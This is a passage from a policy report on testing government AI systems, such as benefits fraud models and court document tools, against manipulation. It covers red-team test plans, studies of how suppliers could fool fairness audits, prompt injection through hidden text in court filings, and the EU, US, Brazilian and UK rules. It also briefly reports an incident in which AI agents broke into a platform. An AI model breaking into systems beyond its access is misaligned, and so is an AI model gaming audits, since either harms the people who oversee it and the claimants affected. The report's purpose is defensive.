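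These were small models with five inputs and synthetic data, and the false answers were chosen to be hard to spot. The exact figures won't transfer to a real fraud model, but the pattern probably will, because a bare "flag" or "pass" contains too little information to identify the claim that produced it.

In the third task, detecting lies by large language models, the auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types. A detector that catches every hidden instruction in last year's test documents could also do badly on new documents.

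Outside testers can get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation that followed a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An agency should settle testers' access before it buys a system, when it has more bargaining power than it would after an incident.

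### How a supplier could behave differently under test

A software supplier could cheat a resilience test by recognising the test claims and sending them to a stricter or fairer version of its model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and temporarily ran cleaner. There is no public evidence that a government supplier has done this, but two studies show how it could work in fairness audits.

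In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider a company that gives an auditor different answers from the ones it gives its users. The auditor can check the answers against cases whose correct result is known, and suspect manipulation if too many are wrong. The researchers prove that this check fails if the company knows exactly what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor therefore has to keep its reference cases private.

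A supplier can cheat even when the test cases are private, because the auditor has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model is normally wrong on 150 of 1,000 test claims, and the auditor allows up to 200 errors. The supplier can change 50 correct answers without exceeding the limit. If all 50 are for claims from one group of 500 people, the changes hide a ten-percentage-point difference in how often the model flags that group.

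In experiments on employment records and photographs, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that companies could hide unfair gaps of 10 to 20 points. Using up to 5,000 test cases left nothing hidden on one easy task, deciding whether a person in a photo was smiling, but some unfairness stayed hidden on the harder tasks. Fraud detection is probably hard too, since even experienced investigators disagree about some claims.

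A supplier that chooses the test data can cheat without changing any answers. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) looked for samples that appeared both fair and representative. They measured fairness by dividing the rate at which one group gets a particular decision by the other group's higher rate. A value of 1 means equal rates, and regulators often ask for at least 0.8. The table gives the highest values they reached without failing any of seven statistical checks.

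| Dataset | True value | Best sample with 10% of records | Best sample with 20% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Adult census | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The fraud data was the easiest to disguise because only about 1% of its records were positive. If a sample of 2,000 records has 20 flags, with five in one group and 15 in the other, swapping a handful of records is enough to make the groups look equal. Benefit fraud is also fairly rare, so an agency should be especially wary of a sample that its supplier picked.

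Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors control the sample, make it large and apply several checks. Agencies hold the claims, so they can draw their own sample. They can also keep some results from random audits as reference cases that the supplier never sees and that never enter the training data.

An agency that runs the model on its own computers can also record a digital fingerprint of the tested file and check that the same file goes into service. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency can send test claims one at a time among ordinary ones, then compare the answers with those in its live records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering, and that it can change its model after a single audit, so the checks have to continue.

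### A sample plan for a benefits fraud model

A hypothetical agency wants to test a new model before using it to screen claims for £570 advances. Its test team has six people: two machine-learning security testers, a fraud investigator, a caseworker, a statistician and a specialist in privacy and discrimination. None of them helped build the model.

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | List outside inputs, write the threat models, and fix the budgets and pass marks |
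| 3–4 | Build the copy and check that it matches the version due for release |
| 5–6 | Attack the model with full access and then with decisions only, and try to poison its training data |
| 7–8 | Send 200 false claims through the pipeline, mixing the flagged ones into reviewers' normal work |
| 9 | Run 300 automated campaigns against the copy, using the reviewers' error rate from the previous stage |
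| 10–13 | Repair the system and measure wrongful flags again |
| 14–15 | Repeat the attacks with full knowledge of the repair |
| 16 | Decide whether to deploy |

Each automated campaign has the same budget as the organised group: 60 claims, 30 simulated days and £3,000. The program doesn't have to wait three days for each decision, but it receives the results in the same ten rounds. The team also tests attacks by a claimant with three attempts and by an insider who knows the weights. The agency gives the staff who monitor claims no warning of weeks 7 and 8, so the team can measure how long the staff take to notice.

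The agency sets these pass marks:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | At most six of the 300 campaigns make a profit |
| Cost per paid false claim | More than £570 |
| Time to detection | No more than five days after the first false claim passes |
| Time to repair | No more than five days for a temporary rule and 60 for a retrained model |
| Wrongful flags | No group's rate rises by more than one percentage point, measured on 4,000 honest claims per group |

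If 6 of 300 independent campaigns succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 4%. A group too small to supply 4,000 honest claims needs a different check, such as having an official read every new flag.

Missing a pass mark sends the system back for repair. Some findings stop deployment until the team has repeated the whole test:

- A claimant without inside knowledge can reliably trigger the automatic payment of false claims.
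- The version due for release is different from the version the team tested.
- Nobody has the authority and technical means to switch the model off within a day.

The official who decides whether to halt a model's launch should not be responsible for launching it on time. If the model is replacing an older one, the official also has to compare the two, because halting a flawed replacement could leave a worse model in service.

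### Does testing do more harm than good?

One objection is that testing helps attackers. A detailed test report explains how to defeat the system, and each tester learns something they could sell. The agency can limit this danger by giving the full report only to the people making repairs. Once the repair is in place, it can still publish the attackers' budgets, the success rates and the effect on wrongful flags. Avoiding tests wouldn't keep the weaknesses secret, since outsiders can look for them by submitting claims. But an agency should make sure it can protect a copy of its model before it creates one.

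Cost is a stronger objection. The plan uses 96 person-weeks. At an assumed £2,000 per week, plus £58,000 for computing and reviewers' time, it costs £250,000. If a group obtained 100 false advances a day, the agency would lose £57,000 daily, so the test would pay for itself by ending the attack five days sooner. It is less clear that a test is worth its cost when losses are smaller. The British advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, so a full test every year would use up at least 15% of that saving. Testing all 157 of Brazil's court projects would cost about £39 million.

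Agencies should therefore reserve full tests for systems that can pay money, refuse people or influence judgments, and use cheaper tests elsewhere. The automated part of testing is getting cheaper. In 2025, each attempt by an AI agent to break a research defence cost at most $3.74. At that price, 300 campaigns would cost about $1,100, although attacking a benefits pipeline might take more work.

Test results go out of date quickly because the agency may retrain the model, attackers may find new methods, and newer AI agents may succeed where older ones failed. The agency can rerun its automated attacks on every new version using the best agents available, and repeat the human stage once a year or after a major change to the process. It should record the model version, attack tools and date with every result, so that nobody relies on an old pass for a system that has since changed.

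## Which laws and rules require governments to test for manipulation?

EU law contains the clearest duty to protect government AI systems from manipulation, but that duty won't apply to new systems until December 2027. American agencies must already test their most consequential systems, though not specifically against attackers. Brazil's courts have detailed advice about attacks, and Britain has a voluntary code.

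| Rules | Public systems covered | Is manipulation named? | Is testing required? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, including benefit decisions | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 for new systems and August 2030 for most existing public ones | Usually the provider, though national authorities can investigate |
| US: budget office memoranda | High-impact uses at federal agencies | Not in the testing duty | Yes, but not by simulated attack | The agency, which reports to the budget office |
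| Brazil: National Council of Justice | AI in courts, except the Supreme Court | Yes, in the 2026 guidance | Audits are required for high-risk systems, but attack tests are only recommended | The courts and the Council |
| UK: AI cyber security code | Any system whose developer or operator adopts the code | Yes | No, only advised | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |

### What Article 15 demands

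The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake, though the list doesn't name it.

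The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 could exclude some kinds of manipulation. A false claim probably counts, because nobody authorises a claimant to lie. But a provider could argue that the article doesn't cover an official who corrupts training data they have permission to edit, or a patent applicant who breaks no rule by wording an application to reach a lenient unit.

Article 15 also requires systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agency that pays unchecked claims and then trains its model on them as examples of honest claims has a similar problem. It is less clear whether a model the agency retrains once a year "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

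Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and to make sure that they meet the Act's other requirements. Together, the two articles imply some testing against attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as a shift in the population a model serves. A provider that tests only for natural shifts would learn little about manipulation. Neither article specifies what resources a simulated attacker should have or what score a system must reach, so a provider could run a weak test and still have results to show an inspector.

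### Which public systems count

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also includes systems used to assess whether beneficiaries are "legitimately entitled" to what they receive, so a model that screens benefit claims for fraud is probably high-risk.

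According to the European Commission, a system that only decides which official should assess a claim falls outside this category because it doesn't evaluate the claim. This exclusion makes sense for protecting claimants from a machine's judgement, but less sense for preventing manipulation, since an applicant who can steer a case to a lenient office may not need to fool anyone else. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft open to consultation, so this boundary may change.

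The Act itself also has gaps. Its high-risk list excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, and software that verifies travel documents. Article 15 therefore generally does not apply to passport gates that accept morphed photographs. The law enforcement category also excludes tax authorities' administrative systems. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Some document summarisers might qualify for this exemption.

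The provider is responsible for meeting Article 15, and a public authority can be a provider. An agency is a provider if it commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that uses a supplier's branded product is normally a deployer, which has lighter duties.

Most providers assess their own systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, biometric systems are the only listed use that may currently need assessment by an outside body. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through those authorities. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

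### Postponed until 2027, or 2030

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before then, the EU published the amendment, which delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the rules because late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

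The rules generally apply to a system that was in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits model that enters service on 1 December 2027 could therefore run unchanged for another 32 months before Article 15 applied to it.

This arrangement may discourage repairs. Retraining a model on new data probably leaves its design unchanged, but replacing a weak model with a different type could make all the duties apply sooner. The European Parliament and Council also extend the grace period to further copies of a system if the first was in service before the deadline, so a supplier could keep selling an old design, along with any weakness in it, to other agencies.

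### The standard that would define a test

Companies and agencies will mostly rely on technical standards to interpret Article 15. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, with separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

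The first AI Act standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The EU cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, and a provider with excellent procedures could still have a model that is easy to fool.

The most important standard here, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, is still a draft. It has sections on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers. It also covers what testers should assume an attacker knows and how to set acceptance criteria. It defines indirect prompt injection, the kind found in court filings, and classifies copying a model through repeated queries as an attack on confidentiality.

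The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes very different behaviour. This suits photographs better than benefit forms, where an applicant can also gain from a large false statement. Testers of administrative systems should instead use the draft's broader definition of model evasion, which doesn't require a small change. The draft also lets a provider use alternatives when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable while defences keep failing, but this allows a reluctant provider to write an explanation instead of running a test.

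The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on the draft cybersecurity standard until 15 July. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several AI Act standards are now expected only by April 2027. The EU took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, providers will have between four and eight months to apply it before the December deadline. The Commission is preparing interim guidance in case the standards are late.

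### American agencies must test, but not attack

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The memoranda bind federal agencies, with exceptions for national security, but not the state governments that run unemployment insurance. A later administration can replace them without going to Congress, as M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from 2024.

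M-25-21 requires an agency to test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it in use and give people a way to appeal. The test must reflect the real-world results the agency expects. An agency that can't see a supplier's code or data must find another way to test, such as querying the system and studying its answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and are supposed to stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

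The testing duty doesn't specifically require simulated attacks. An agency could run 10,000 past claims through a fraud model and measure its mistakes, which would show how the model handles ordinary claims but not claims designed to fool it. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary.

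Evidence of compliance comes mainly from the agencies themselves. They also decide which uses are high-impact, and they did not have to test the 110 uses they reclassified in the 2025 inventory. Even an accurate report that an agency has tested a system doesn't reveal whether anyone tried to manipulate it.

The 2026 federal measures on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, hardly apply to agency decision systems. They concern how AI companies test and release those models, and a benefits fraud classifier isn't a frontier model. An agency might build a document summariser on a frontier model, but tests of the model before release can't show whether the agency's software passes it white text hidden in a PDF.

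### Binding rules and advice in Brazil's courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) has issued two documents with different legal force. Resolution 615, from March 2025, binds the courts under the Council's administrative control. It requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk AI systems, but courts rate more than two thirds of their projects as low risk.

The June 2026 guidance on prompt injection is a technical note in which CNJ writes to the courts "to propose" measures. CNJ phrases these as recommendations and leaves binding rules for later. In its decision approving the note, CNJ relied on the resolution's general provisions on security and risk prevention. A court that skips the recommended attack tests therefore breaks no specific rule, though after an incident it might struggle to argue that it had taken security seriously.

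The note could still have some binding effect, because CNJ suggests that courts consider a system's exposure to manipulation when they rate its risk under the resolution. If a court then moved a summarising tool from low to high risk, the resolution would require audits of it.

The Council has no authority over Brazil's Supreme Court, where lawyers have also hidden instructions in filings. Its rules don't cover the country's benefits or tax agencies either.

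### Britain's voluntary code

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles and covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Developers who follow it test systems for security before release, and operators test them again before deployment, preferably with independent testers who know the technology.

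The code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can cite this specific standard in contracts, but it doesn't make the tests compulsory. Following it also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it isn't one of the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for that law.

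British government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, but they can do so without ever testing the tools by attacking them.

### Would binding duties help?

The best argument for requiring tests is that agencies have little reason to test voluntarily, because other people bear most of the harm from an undetected weakness. The argument is stronger when agencies share systems. CNJ points out that a local weakness can spread when several courts use the same platform, so a court that skips a test to save money may expose the others.

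Opponents of strict duties worry about cost and delay. *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers by Fatima, argues that excessive precaution harms innovation and that governments should support secure development with resources and frameworks. It offers no measurements, but delay can be expensive. Britain's advances model directly saved at most about £1.7 million a year, so holding back a similar model for six months could cost up to £830,000, more than three times the estimated cost of a full resilience test.

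Rules can also produce paperwork instead of security, as CNJ feared. An agency can document a threat model, run a few old attacks and file the results without learning how well a determined fraud group could manipulate the system.

These objections apply more to badly designed duties than to duties in general. A narrow rule could require testers who didn't build the system to run adaptive attacks on any system used to pay money, refuse people or influence judgments, and to record the attacker's budget and the success rate. It could leave the methods open and exempt low-stakes tools. An agency could still run a weak test, but outsiders could recognise it more easily. There is no direct evidence yet that such a rule reduces manipulation, because none of these jurisdictions has enforced one for long enough to compare results.

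### What a contract can require now

Agencies can demand better security from their suppliers without a new law. M-25-22 already directs American agencies to ensure that they can monitor and evaluate the AI they buy, and to prevent vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent.

CNJ recommends more specific terms for future court contracts. Suppliers would have to document the system's architecture, plan for incidents, and build in the document screening, output filters, logs and source links described earlier. The terms don't include a right to test the system by attacking it, although the same note recommends adversarial audits. If a court copied only the contract terms, its supplier could refuse to let the auditors in.

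A contract for a system that makes or influences decisions should therefore also include:

- access for independent testers, including raw scores and enough queries to measure wrongful flags in each group
- permission to run adaptive attacks on a copy, and to repeat them after every repair
- a digital fingerprint of each model version, and notice before the supplier changes it
- separate deadlines for temporary rules and retrained models
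- prompt warning if the supplier learns of a weakness through another customer
- records of the model version, instructions and settings behind each output

Suppliers will charge for some of this, and a small agency may have little power to insist. Several agencies buying the same product could negotiate together and share the cost of one test of the model, though each would still have to test its own thresholds and reviewers.

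Existing contracts are harder to change. CNJ recommends adapting them gradually and in proportion to risk, without interrupting essential services. Until a supplier agrees to new terms, an agency can check any part of the pipeline it runs itself and, if its contract allows, submit invented claims or documents through a test account.
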